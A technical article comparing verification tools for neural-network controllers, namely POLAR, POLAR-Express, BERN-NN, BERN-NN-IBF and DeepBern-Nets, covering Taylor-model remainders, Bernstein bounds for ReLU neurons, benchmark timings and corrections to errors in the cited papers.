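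q₂ + J₂ + Q₂W₂·J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁·I₁.

POLAR multiplies the matrices first and applies the product to I₁, so errors that cancel between the layers do cancel.

For instance, suppose that both layers have two sigmoid neurons with slope 1/4, one that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts the second from the first. Each input to the first layer has an error of ±0.1. Enclosing the errors in a box after each layer gives ±0.05 after the first layer and ±0.025 after the second. But taking the sum and difference twice returns the original two numbers, doubled, so the product of the four matrices is 1/8 times the identity, and the true error is ±0.0125. After four such layers, the box would be four times too wide in each direction.

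In the small network from the ICLR manuscript, symbolic remainders reduced the output's remainder from ±0.132 to ±0.069. The polynomial part varied by less than ±0.02 in both cases, so the output was still close to a plain range.

POLAR still has to turn the stored errors into an interval to handle the quadratic and higher terms and to find the input range of the next neuron. Storing the errors helps here too, because POLAR computes the interval from the multiplied matrices instead of a chain of boxes.

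However, each new layer has to update all the stored matrices. In a controller with three hidden layers and an output layer, this takes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 matrix products, and with ten layers in total it takes 45. The time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas the time for plain propagation grows linearly. The matrices' dimensions are at most the width of the widest layer. For controllers with a few layers of 64 neurons, six products of matrices no larger than 64 × 64 add little time to the polynomial arithmetic.

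Huang and colleagues took the idea from work on differential equations, where quadratic run time is a more serious problem because a long computation can have thousands of time steps. *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) limits the number of matrices the tool may store. When the store is full, the tool clears it, takes one ordinary step with a box, and starts again. The run time is then linear in the number of steps, and a larger store gives more accurate results.

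Chen and Sankaranarayanan also distinguish symbolic remainders from preconditioning. Preconditioning shrinks the new error within a step, while symbolic remainders limit how errors from earlier steps accumulate. A tool could use both.

### The quadrotor experiment

Huang and colleagues measured what each technique contributes by switching the techniques on and off in the analysis of a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three control inputs. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, and the analysis covers 50 control steps. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to complete three of those steps.

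The table shows the width of the remainder for the state variable x₃ after the last step, in thousandths, with the run time in seconds in brackets. A dash means that the tool could not complete all 50 steps. With both techniques on, POLAR made 9,600 choices (192 neurons in each of 50 steps), and the last column shows the share in which it chose the Bernstein polynomial.

| Radius of initial set | Degree | Taylor only | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein | With both | Bernstein chosen |
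|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 (229) | 0.13 (233) | 0.68 (228) | 0.12 (231) | 1.34% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 (273) | 0.065 (251) | 0.50 (274) | 0.065 (251) | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 (332) | 0.062 (270) | 0.47 (336) | 0.062 (270) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 2.3 (319) | 10 (325) | 1.1 (289) | 4.80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 (352) | 0.22 (287) | 1.7 (349) | 0.22 (287) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 (431) | 0.19 (304) | 1.5 (427) | 0.19 (304) | 0% |
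| 0.2 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 (721) | 1.9 (412) | 7.8 (670) | 1.6 (394) | 0.77% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 (761) | 0.92 (403) | 4.7 (728) | 0.81 (396) | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | 2 or 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 (1,533) | 3.25% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from symbolic remainders. At radius 0.05 and degree 2, they make the remainder almost six times narrower and add four seconds to a run of nearly four minutes. Across all the settings where plain Taylor models finish, they make it five to eight times narrower. Bernstein polynomials on their own narrow the remainder by only 4 to 13 per cent.

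The choice of polynomial matters when the analysis is close to failing. At radius 0.1 and degree 2, plain Taylor models fail, but adding the Bernstein option lets the run finish. With symbolic remainders at the same setting, adding the Bernstein option halves the remainder. At radius 0.4, the analysis completes all 50 steps only at degree 4 with both the Bernstein option and symbolic remainders, and it takes 1,533 seconds. In that run, POLAR chose the Bernstein polynomial about 310 times out of 9,600.

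Even without symbolic remainders, POLAR chose the Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in every setting. Huang and colleagues explain that the two polynomials are about equally accurate on narrow ranges, where the Lagrange remainder is tighter than the sampled one. But the Taylor polynomial seems to be more accurate on such ranges, judging by the sigmoid figures above. On [−0.5, 0.5], the Bernstein polynomial's actual error is about 12 times the Taylor polynomial's, so POLAR would reject it even if its error bound were exact. Symbolic remainders narrow the range of each neuron's input, and with them POLAR chose Bernstein polynomials less often, in several settings never, which is consistent with the Taylor polynomial being more accurate on narrow ranges.

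For a sigmoid controller with a small initial set, then, the Bernstein option is a safeguard that POLAR rarely needs. The experiment provides no evidence about ReLU controllers, which POLAR could not analyse without the Bernstein option.

### Tighter bounds can shorten the run

At radius 0.2 and degree 3, the most precise configuration is also the fastest. Turning on both techniques cuts the run time by 45 per cent, from 721 seconds to 394, and makes the remainder more than five times narrower. Symbolic remainders alone cut the time to 412 seconds. At radius 0.05 and degree 2, the four configurations take almost the same time, between 228 and 233 seconds.

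A higher degree can also reduce both the remainder and the run time. With symbolic remainders at radius 0.1, going from degree 2 to degree 3 cut the remainder to a tenth and the time from 319 seconds to 287. Degree 4 took 304 seconds and reduced the remainder by only another 14 per cent. The fastest degree depends on the size of the initial set. With both techniques on, degree 2 was fastest at radius 0.05 and degree 3 at radius 0.1. At radius 0.2, degrees 3 and 4 finished within two seconds of each other, but degree 4 gave half the remainder. At radius 0.4, only degree 4 worked.

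Huang and colleagues say the savings arise because a tighter over-approximation leaves the tool less of the state space to explore. All the completed runs cover the same 50 control steps, so the saving must come from faster steps. Conversely, when Wang and colleagues combined a fast network verifier, α,β-CROWN, with Flow*, they found that loose bounds on the controller slowed the flowpipe computation in later control steps.

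Chen and Sankaranarayanan introduced symbolic remainders using an oscillator that models the concentrations of two substances in an enzyme reaction over 10 time units, with small uncertainties in the reaction rates. Flow* without symbolic remainders failed at time 4.44. With time steps a tenth as long and a higher degree, it still failed at time 4.51, after 182 seconds of computing. With symbolic remainders and the original settings, it covered all 10 time units in 18 seconds. Shorter steps and a higher degree barely helped because they reduce only the new error in each step, and the analysis failed because old errors accumulated.

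Narrowing the remainder stops saving time once the remainder is small compared with the polynomial part. At radius 0.05, with both techniques on, going from degree 3 to degree 4 narrowed the remainder by 5 per cent but lengthened the run by 8 per cent.

### How run time grows

Degree has a surprisingly small effect on run time. A polynomial in 12 variables can have 20 times as many terms at degree 4 (1,820) as at degree 2 (91), but at radius 0.05, with both techniques on, the run time rises by only 17 per cent, from 231 seconds to 270. Most of the possible terms must be absent or too small to keep.

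Network size affects run time more, but the growth is moderate. A larger network requires more polynomials, but the maximum number of terms in each stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested quadrotor controllers at radius 0.05, with two to five hidden layers of 64 to 200 neurons each, or 128 to 1,000 hidden neurons in total. The run times in their plot range from a few hundred seconds to roughly 2,500 seconds. POLAR proved for every controller that the quadrotor reaches its target.

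The controller takes up most of the run time on this system. Wang and colleagues measured 809 seconds for the network and 198 seconds for the plant on a single thread, using a version of the tool that treats sigmoid networks the same way POLAR does. Handling the network faster would therefore help here, whereas the plant was the bottleneck for many of Sherlock's benchmarks.

The size of the initial set has the strongest effect on run time. At degree 4 with both techniques on, successive doublings of the radius from 0.05 to 0.4 multiply the run time by 1.1, 1.3 and 3.9. Doubling the radius makes a linear term in the initial state twice as large and a fourth-degree term 16 times as large, so terms that the tool could drop on a small set become too large to drop. Huang and colleagues note that the same growth occurs for differential equations without a network.

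One could instead split a large set into smaller ones, but the run time grows quickly when splitting along many dimensions. Halving the set of radius 0.4 along six of the 12 variables would give 64 pieces. If each took as long as the set of radius 0.2, the total would be about seven hours, compared with 26 minutes for the single run. Splitting along one or two variables would be practical, if that were enough to control the remainder.

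Settings can matter as much as any of this. For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues gave all tools the same degree and time step, which was not the best setting for POLAR. On the first ReachNN plant, POLAR took 12 to 20 seconds with the shared settings, but half a second with degree 4 and a single integration step per control step, because the more accurate polynomial allowed much longer steps. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for each benchmark and needed about 11 seconds on one thread for a rigid body with six states and a sigmoid controller, compared with 201 seconds in the POLAR paper. Wang's team used a computer with a lower clock speed, so most of the 19-fold difference probably comes from the settings.

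## POLAR-Express: a tighter Bernstein bound for ReLU controllers

The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU never falls below the ReLU itself, but POLAR's sampled error bound allows for errors on both sides of the polynomial, as it does for any other continuous function. POLAR-Express, the 2023 successor to POLAR, uses the one-sided error to halve the remainder and skip the sampling. It also divides the work on each layer among several processor threads. POLAR-Express keeps POLAR's symbolic remainders and its way of choosing between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials, so the two tools are identical on a single thread for a network without ReLU neurons.

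Wang and colleagues list the ReLU rule as new in POLAR-Express, but it already appears in the extended version of the POLAR paper. Huang and colleagues report there that they first used it in their entry to the 2022 tool competition.

### The rule for one neuron

Let [a, b] be the range of a ReLU neuron's input. If a ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and the tool returns x with no remainder. If b ≤ 0, it returns 0 with no remainder. Otherwise the range extends to both sides of zero. The tool then computes the Bernstein polynomial p of the chosen degree, evaluates it at zero, and returns the Taylor model

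(p(x) − p(0)/2, [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2]).

This is valid if the ReLU lies between p(x) − p(0) and p(x) on the whole range, which takes two steps to prove.

The first step is to show that p is never below the ReLU, using an argument that works for any convex function f. Through each point on the graph of f, there is a straight line that is never above f. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of sampled values, so the Bernstein polynomial p of f is at least as large as that of the line. Bernstein polynomials reproduce straight lines exactly, so p is never below the line. The line equals f at the chosen point, so p is at least f there.

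The second step shows that the gap is largest at zero. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is also convex, so the slope of p never decreases. The slope at a equals the slope between the first two samples, which is at least 0, and the slope at b equals the slope between the last two, which is at most 1. The slope of p therefore stays between 0 and 1. The ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero, so the gap never shrinks as x increases towards zero, and slope 1 to the right, so the gap never grows after that. At zero the ReLU is 0, so the maximum gap is p(0).

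In a 2024 guide to the tool, Yang, Zhan and colleagues describe the lower bound as p shifted down by p(0)/2. That bound would equal p(0)/2 at x = 0, above the true value of 0, so the shift has to be p(0). The Taylor model in the same guide is correct.

Sigmoid and tanh are convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. If a neuron's range lies on one side, their Bernstein polynomials also err in only one direction, but no simple formula locates the largest gap. POLAR-Express keeps the sampled bound for both functions.

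### How the error falls with the degree

The gap depends on where zero lies in the range. The table gives p(0) for a symmetric range and for one that extends twice as far to the right of zero as to the left. In each case, the remainder is ±p(0)/2.

| Degree | p(0) on [−1, 1] | p(0) on [−1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 3/16 = 0.188 | 0.296 |
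| 8 | 35/256 = 0.137 | 0.205 |

On [−1, 1], degrees 2 and 3 give the same polynomial, (x + 1)²/4, because the cubic terms cancel. Whenever the ReLU's kink falls on one of the sample points for a given degree, the next degree up gives the same polynomial. On [−1, 2], degree 3 improves on degree 2 by a third, but degree 4 adds nothing because the degree-3 samples, at −1, 0, 1 and 2, include the kink at 0. A higher degree never makes the bound worse, since for a convex function the polynomial of degree k + 1 lies on or below the one of degree k.

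On [−1, 1] with an even degree k, p(0) is C(k, k/2)/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is close to 0.4/√k for large k. Halving the error therefore takes about four times the degree, and a remainder of ±0.01 would take a degree of about 400.

Narrowing the input range works much better. Halving the range on both sides of zero halves p(0) at any degree, and the error vanishes once the range no longer contains zero. Halving the range still helps more for a smooth activation function, where it divides the degree-3 Taylor remainder by at least 16.

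Wang and colleagues call the remainder tight, and it is the narrowest interval that covers their polynomial's error. But other polynomials of the same degree fit the ReLU better. On [−1, 1], x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of the ReLU, while the shifted Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 needs a remainder of ±1/8. The advantage of the Bernstein polynomial is that simple formulas give its coefficients and error bound on every range.

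### Degree 1 and the usual linear relaxation

At degree 1, p is the line from (a, 0) to (b, b), with slope b/(b − a). The rule encloses the ReLU between this line and a parallel line through the origin. On [−1, 1], the Taylor model is 0.5x + 0.25 with remainder ±0.25.

No other pair of parallel lines gives a narrower band. A band between lines of slope s must be at least s·|a| wide to cover the left end of the range and at least (1 − s)·b wide to cover the right end. The larger of these widths is smallest when the two are equal, which gives s = b/(b − a). *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, introduced the network verifier DeepZ, which encloses activation functions in the same way. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers describe the enclosures as area-minimising parallelograms. So at degree 1, POLAR-Express treats a single ReLU neuron just as a standard linear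 method does.

Linear methods that allow the upper and lower bounds to have different slopes can do better than this. The tightest convex enclosure of the ReLU is the triangle bounded by 0, x and the line from (a, 0) to (b, b), which has half the area of the parallelogram. A Taylor model cannot represent the triangle, because its upper and lower bounds are shifted copies of one polynomial, but that polynomial can be curved. On [−1, 1], the degree-2 band has an area of 0.5, the same as the triangle, and the degree-4 band has an area of 0.375.

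*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses the correspondence in the other direction. A linear Taylor model amounts to a pair of linear bounds with the same slope, so the paper constrains the verifier CROWN to produce such pairs, which then fit into Taylor models. CROWN works backwards from the network's output and takes the later layers into account. According to the paper, this often gives much tighter bounds than propagating linear Taylor models forward one layer at a time, so the match at a single neuron does not carry over to the whole network.

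### Against the sampled bound

For the degree-2 polynomial on [−1, 1], POLAR's sampled bound gives a remainder of ±0.40 with 10 samples, ±0.265 with 100 and ±0.2515 with 1,000. This symmetric remainder cannot fall below ±0.25, because the polynomial is 0.25 too high at zero. The new rule evaluates the polynomial once and gives ±0.125.

Wang and colleagues compared the two bounds on plant 5 from the ReachNN experiments, with its ReLU controller. With the same settings, POLAR took 7.1 seconds and POLAR-Express took 1.8, with visibly tighter flowpipes. The 1.8 seconds matches POLAR-Express's single-thread time, so multithreading does not explain the speed-up. Almost all of it must come from the network computation, since the plant computation took only 0.02 seconds.

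This is a single benchmark with an initial box 0.02 wide, and Wang and colleagues show the difference in tightness only in a plot. They did not test how much the rule helps on larger initial sets, where more neurons would have ranges that contain zero.

The tool now analyses ReLU controllers fastest. On one thread, the network part of plant 1 took 0.09 seconds with the ReLU controller, 1.0 with the sigmoid and 2.6 with the tanh. For plant 5, the times were 1.8, 3.7 and 3.8 seconds. Many ReLU neurons need no approximation, while a sigmoid neuron still needs two candidate polynomials and sampling. Part of the difference may come from the settings, which Wang and colleagues tuned for each benchmark.

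### Two degrees to set

The user sets the degree of the Bernstein polynomials and the maximum degree of the Taylor models separately. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measured how each affects the run time when POLAR-Express runs in real time on a simulated robot. A ReLU controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons controls the robot as it turns left. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool computes the set of positions the robot could occupy over the next ten steps. If that set overlaps an obstacle, a conventional controller takes over until the network is provably safe again.

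Raising the Bernstein degree added little run time, but raising the Taylor model degree added a lot, and only Taylor model degrees up to 3 met the 0.2-second limit. A Bernstein polynomial has one variable, so each extra degree adds one coefficient and one more multiplication of Taylor models. A higher Taylor model degree adds terms to every polynomial in the network. Yang and colleagues used degree 2 for both by default.

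Gaining accuracy from a high Bernstein degree takes more computation because the Taylor model must also keep the extra terms. Suppose a neuron's input is a state variable x in [−1, 1]. The degree-4 Bernstein polynomial is (3 + 8x + 6x² − x⁴)/16, and its error has a width of 3/16. If the Taylor models stop at degree 2, the tool moves −x⁴/16 into the remainder, which adds 1/16. The total width is then 1/4, the same as for the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial.

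The example in the 2024 guide uses generous settings, with Bernstein degree 4 and Taylor model degree 6. It took 11 seconds on plant 1 with a controller that has ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output. Wang and colleagues used tuned settings and proved the same property for that controller in 0.17 seconds on one thread. The computers may differ in speed, but probably not by enough to explain the whole 65-fold difference.

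### Splitting a layer among threads

Like Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express can process the neurons of a layer in parallel. For each layer, it first divides the weighted sums of the incoming Taylor models among threads, one sum for each neuron, and then does the same with the activation functions. The next layer depends on all the results, so it cannot start until the slowest thread has finished. POLAR-Express does not parallelize the plant computation.

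Wang and colleagues timed the tool with 1 and 12 threads on a six-core laptop processor. The table shows the time for the network part alone. The last column is the single-thread time divided by the number of hidden neurons and control steps.

| Controller | Hidden layers × neurons | 1 thread (s) | 12 threads (s) | Time per neuron and step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, ReLU | 2 × 20 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
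| TORA, ReLU | 3 × 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Plant 5, ReLU | 3 × 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Plant 1, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Plant 5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh | 2 × 64 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Plant 3, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Quadrotor, 12 states, sigmoid | 3 × 64 | 809 | 317 | 84 |

Starting and coordinating threads takes time, so threads help only if each neuron involves enough work. Except for plant 5's controllers, threads slowed down every controller that needed less than half a millisecond per neuron and step, and sped up every one that needed 0.7 milliseconds or more. Plant 5's four controllers have the widest layers, which should suit parallel processing, but all four ran slower with 12 threads.

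The 12-state quadrotor gains most from multithreading because its polynomials are the longest. Still, 12 threads make the network part only 2.6 times as fast. The plant part still takes about 200 seconds, so the total falls from 1,007 seconds to 529, a factor of 1.9. For the docking spacecraft, where the plant part takes longer than the network part, the total falls by only 18 per cent.

All 12 controllers with ReLU hidden layers ran slower with multithreading, probably because the new rule leaves little work for each neuron. None of their plants has more than four state variables, so multithreading might still help a ReLU controller on a larger system. The slowdowns are all under a second, which hardly matters when the tool runs offline but matters a lot for a robot that needs an answer every 0.2 seconds. On plant 2's ReLU controller, which is smaller than the robot's, multithreading raised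 the time for ten control steps from 0.02 seconds to 0.13.

Graphics processors can pass many initial sets through the network at once. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* does this with linear Taylor models. In one test, splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70 per cent, while the run time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

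### Scaling and switching around the network

POLAR-Express also handles the steps before and after the network, such as the docking spacecraft's input scaling. The user describes these steps as rules, each with a condition on the variables and a formula to apply. The conditions must not overlap. For each rule, the tool intersects the current Taylor model with the condition and applies the formula to the result. The exact intersection is usually not a Taylor model, so the tool encloses it in one by shrinking the box over which the polynomial's variables range.

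Such rules can describe controllers that jump between fixed actions, which no polynomial can approximate closely. In one benchmark, a quadrotor has to stay close to a moving reference point, and its network selects one action from a finite list. Wang and colleagues proved in 13.1 seconds that the quadrotor stays within the allowed distance for all 30 control steps.

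## BERN-NN: upper and lower Bernstein polynomials computed on a GPU

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) encloses a ReLU between the same two curves as POLAR-Express, the Bernstein polynomial p and a copy shifted down by p(0). POLAR-Express merges the two into one polynomial with a remainder, while BERN-NN carries an upper and a lower polynomial through the network for every neuron. It stores each polynomial by its Bernstein coefficients, which give its range with very little computation, and does the arithmetic on a GPU.

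### Reading a range from the coefficients

ReachNN and POLAR approximate a function by putting sampled values into the Bernstein formula. The same formula can exactly reproduce any polynomial of degree at most k on an interval, using a unique set of numbers c₀, …, c_k called its Bernstein coefficients. On the interval, the polynomial's value is a weighted average of these coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest, and a tool can bound the polynomial without any optimisation.

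On [0, 1], the quadratic a + bx + cx² has Bernstein coefficients a, a + b/2 and a + b + c. For x² − x these are 0, −0.5 and 0, so the range lies within [−0.5, 0]. The true range is [−0.25, 0], and bounding the two terms separately gave [−1, 1]. The first and last coefficients equal the polynomial's values at the ends of the interval, so a bound from either one is exact.

These coefficients differ from samples of the polynomial. At degree 3, the samples of x² − x are 0, −2/9, −2/9 and 0, but −2/9 is not a valid lower bound. The definitions in the BERN-NN paper do not clearly distinguish the two, but its arithmetic uses the exact coefficients.

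Cutting the interval tightens the bound, and the new coefficients come from repeatedly averaging neighbouring ones. For x² − x, cutting in the middle turns the coefficients 0, −0.5, 0 into −0.25, −0.25 after one round of averaging and −0.25 after the second. The left half then has the coefficients 0, −0.25, −0.25 and the right half has the same numbers in reverse. Both halves give the exact range because the cut falls at the minimum. With five equal pieces, the middle one has the coefficients −0.24, −0.26, −0.24, and the overall bound is [−0.26, 0]. Interval arithmetic on the same five pieces gives [−0.44, 0.2]. For a quadratic, the overestimate at an interior minimum shrinks at least as fast as the square of the piece's width. Writing the polynomial at a higher degree also tightens the bound, but slowly. At degree 8, the lower bound for x² − x is still −0.286.

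### From one layer to the next

BERN-NN starts with the network's inputs, which are their own upper and lower polynomials. In each hidden layer it then takes four steps.

1. To get the upper polynomial of a neuron's input, it multiplies positive weights by the upper polynomials of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower ones, and adds the bias. For the lower polynomial it swaps the two.
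2. It takes the smallest coefficient of the lower polynomial and the largest coefficient of the upper one as the range [a, b] of the neuron's input.
3. It computes the Bernstein polynomial p of the ReLU on [a, b], at a degree that the user chooses.
4. It substitutes the upper input polynomial into p, and the lower one into p − p(0).

The result is valid because the ReLU never decreases, so a lower bound on its input also gives a lower bound on its output.

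Fatnassi and Yamamoto measured tightness for a single neuron as the area between the upper and lower polynomials. On [−6, 10] they obtained 37.5 at degree 2, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8. They give 80 for both the triangle and the parallelogram that linear methods use, but the correct areas are 30 and 60. On this range, the degree-2 polynomials are looser than the triangle and the degree-3 polynomials are only slightly tighter.

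The successor, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues (2024), in *BERN-NN-IBF*, replaces the lower curve. Among the convex quadratics that stay below the ReLU on [−m, u], it picks the one that leaves the smallest area. The optimum is always one of three functions:

- 0, if m is more than twice u;
- x, if u is more than twice m;
- x(x + m)/(u + m) otherwise.

On [−1, 1] the lower polynomial is x(x + 1)/2, which touches the ReLU at −1, 0 and 1. The area between the upper and lower curves falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and on [−6, 10] from 37.5 to 26.7. Like the triangle, these bounds do not fit into a Taylor model.

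The upper curve is not optimal, though Fatnassi and colleagues kept it because they thought it was. On [−1, 1], the quadratic x²/2 + x/2 + 1/8 also stays above the ReLU, and leaves half as much area between itself and the ReLU as the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial does.

### Polynomials as tensors

BERN-NN stores the Bernstein coefficients of a polynomial in a tensor, an array with one axis for each network input. To add two polynomials, it rewrites them at the same degree, then adds the arrays entry by entry. To multiply them, it scales the coefficients by binomial coefficients, convolves the arrays and divides by the binomial coefficients of the new degree. For example, 1 + x has the Bernstein coefficients 1 and 2 on [0, 1]. Convolving this pair with itself gives 1, 4, 4, and dividing by 1, 2, 1 gives 1, 2, 4, the coefficients of (1 + x)². All the neurons in a layer produce arrays of the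 same shape, so the tool can stack them and apply the next layer's weights in one operation.

BERN-NN keeps the high-degree terms that POLAR moves into a remainder, so the degree multiplies at every layer. With degree-2 ReLU polynomials, the degree is 2 after one hidden layer, 4 after two and 8 after three. An array for n inputs has (degree + 1)ⁿ entries.

| Inputs | Coefficients after 2 hidden layers | After 3 | After 4 |
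|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 81 | 289 |
| 4 | 625 | 6,561 | 83,521 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 531,441 | 24 million |
| 12 | 244 million | 282 billion | 580 trillion |

With 12 inputs, one polynomial after two hidden layers takes about 1 GB in single precision, and a layer of 64 neurons needs 128 of them. To limit memory growth, BERN-NN has an option to replace the polynomials with linear bounds every few layers, which reduces accuracy. Fatnassi and Yamamoto left this option off in their experiments.

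### What the implicit form saves

BERN-NN-IBF stores a polynomial as a list of terms. Each term, such as x₁³x₂², is a product of functions of one variable, so the tool stores one short row of coefficients per variable instead of the full array of their products. A polynomial with t terms in n variables takes n·t·(degree + 1) numbers. A polynomial of total degree 4 in 12 variables has at most 1,820 different terms, so it needs at most about 109,000 numbers, compared with 244 million for the full array.

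However, multiplying two polynomials in this form pairs every term of one with every term of the other, so the list grows quickly unless the tool merges like terms. Fatnassi and colleagues say that memory use can still be exponential in the worst case, but that the number of terms grows more slowly in practice. They tested random networks with five layers and 25 neurons in each hidden layer. With 10 GB of memory, BERN-NN failed at 6 inputs, while BERN-NN-IBF handled 25. With 20 GB, the limits were 8 inputs for BERN-NN and 47 for BERN-NN-IBF.

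BERN-NN-IBF no longer stores every entry of the full array, but it still has to compute each one to find a range. With 25 inputs, each array has 3²⁵ entries, or about 850 billion, after a single hidden layer. The memory test does not include run times, and the tool seems unlikely to finish such a search in a reasonable time.

BERN-NN has a shortcut for inputs that are never negative, which evaluates only two entries of the array. Fatnassi and colleagues report that it is much faster and has little effect on the bounds. But for x² − x on [0, 1], the two corner entries are both 0, which would give the incorrect range [0, 0]. Choosing the corner separately for each term would be valid, but that is ordinary interval arithmetic and gives [−1, 1] again. The paper does not specify which method the shortcut uses.

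### Results on output ranges

The experiments with BERN-NN and BERN-NN-IBF bound a network's output over a box of inputs, and none of them includes a plant. BERN-NN, the original tool, ran on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, and bounded random networks with more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes. Its run time grew slowly up to about seven inputs and much faster after that.

Fatnassi and Yamamoto also tested six ReLU controllers from the POLAR benchmarks, on boxes with sides of 2 to 6. They measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds. BERN-NN had the smallest gap on five controllers. POLAR's gap was 5 to 23 times as large, but POLAR was faster on all six controllers and took at most a quarter of the time on four of them. The boxes are far wider than those in most closed-loop tests, and the paper does not report POLAR's settings.

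The 2024 paper repeated the test on A100 data-centre GPUs with a different measure, the width of the output range divided by the volume of the input box. The table gives this measure for each tool, followed by the run time in seconds in brackets. SIA (symbolic interval analysis) is a fast method that uses linear bounds.

| Controller | Inputs | SIA | CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
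| 1 | 2 | 2.55 (0.01) | 3.64 (2.4) | 1.44 (0.55) | 1.72 (0.22) |
| 2 | 2 | 9.79 (0.01) | 8.57 (2.9) | 9.63 (0.85) | 9.00 (0.48) |
| 3 | 2 | 1.03 (0.01) | 0.74 (2.9) | 1.11 (0.84) | 0.84 (0.36) |
| 4 | 3 | 8.55 (0.01) | 15.9 (2.7) | 8.92 (0.92) | 7.16 (0.30) |
| 5 | 3 | 53.4 (0.01) | 77.7 (2.9) | 54.8 (18.4) | 42.7 (7.7) |
| 6 | 4 | 2.80 (0.01) | 3.26 (3.1) | 3.45 (1.3) | 2.14 (0.54) |

BERN-NN-IBF gave the most accurate bounds on only three of the six controllers, although Fatnassi and colleagues write that it "invariably" did. Its ranges were 8 to 33 per cent narrower than SIA's, but it took 17 to 550 times as long. It was about two to three times as fast as BERN-NN. BERN-NN gave looser bounds than SIA on four controllers, despite taking at least 40 times as long.

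The larger test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. BERN-NN-IBF ran faster than CROWN and produced tighter bounds on all ten properties.

One could use either tool in a control loop by taking the average of the upper and lower polynomials as a Taylor model's polynomial and half the largest gap between them as its remainder. But the tool would then have to run at every control step, which on controller 5 would take more than six minutes for 50 steps, not counting the time to analyse the plant. POLAR-Express analysed a full run of plant 5, whose controller also has layers of 100 neurons, in 1.8 seconds, although from a much smaller box.

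### DeepBern-Nets: making the activation a polynomial

A designer who can still choose the network does not need to approximate the activation function. In *DeepBern-Nets* (2023), Khedr and Shoukry, who also worked on BERN-NN, train networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. Training adjusts each neuron's polynomial coefficients along with the weights.

A Bernstein polynomial is defined on an interval, so the designer first fixes a box that contains every input the network will receive. At each training step, the program propagates this box through the layers, using interval arithmetic for the weights and the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients for the activations. It stores the input interval of each neuron. After training, the coefficients of the last activation layer already give its range over the whole box.

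For a smaller box, the Bern-IBP method propagates the new intervals and recomputes each neuron's coefficients on its narrower range. Khedr and Shoukry give the example x³ + x² − x + 1. On [0, 1], its coefficients are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, so the bound is [0.67, 2]. On [0.6, 0.8], the new coefficients give [0.976, 1.352], which is exact because the function only increases there.

This asks a good deal of the designer.

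- An existing ReLU or tanh controller is no use as it stands, so the designer has to train a new network.
- The state has to stay inside the box fixed before training. At x = 2, the cubic above equals 11, although its largest coefficient on [0, 1] is 2. A proof therefore also has to show that the closed loop never leaves the box.
- Updating the intervals adds 0.2 to 5 times the normal training time, depending on the degree and the size of the network. The degree is also one more setting to tune.

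Training is more stable than with ordinary polynomial activations. Khedr and Shoukry bound the slope of a degree-n activation by 2n times the largest absolute value of its coefficients. This bound should also be divided by the width of the neuron's interval, so as printed it can fail on intervals narrower than 1.

### What the trained networks achieve

The main experiments again concern output ranges, here for image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs. They tested whether a small change to every pixel could alter the predicted class. On an RTX 2080 Ti, Bern-IBP took between 1.4 and 4.5 seconds per test, including for a network with 1.2 million parameters. For one network trained on handwritten digits, it proved 89 per cent of the test images safe when pixels could change by 0.01, and an attack showed that at most 96 per cent could be safe. For the largest network, trained on colour photographs,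 Bern-IBP proved 15 per cent safe at the larger of two pixel changes, and the upper limit from the attack was 37 per cent.

Ordinary interval propagation proved nothing about any of these networks, but it is a weak baseline because it ignores the special form of the activations. Khedr and Shoukry also claimed state-of-the-art results for networks trained with these bounds in their 2023 version, but in the published 2024 version they say they do not claim the best results, since those usually require much longer training.

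In the only closed-loop experiment, Khedr and Shoukry trained ReLU and Bernstein controllers on the same data for a quadrotor with six state variables and linear dynamics, and computed reachable sets up to a horizon of 6. The computed sets were much closer in volume to the true reachable sets for the Bernstein controller than for the ReLU controller, whose sets were computed with CROWN and α-CROWN. They estimated the true volumes by sampling. They show the result only in a plot, and the linear dynamics and short horizon make this an easy test.

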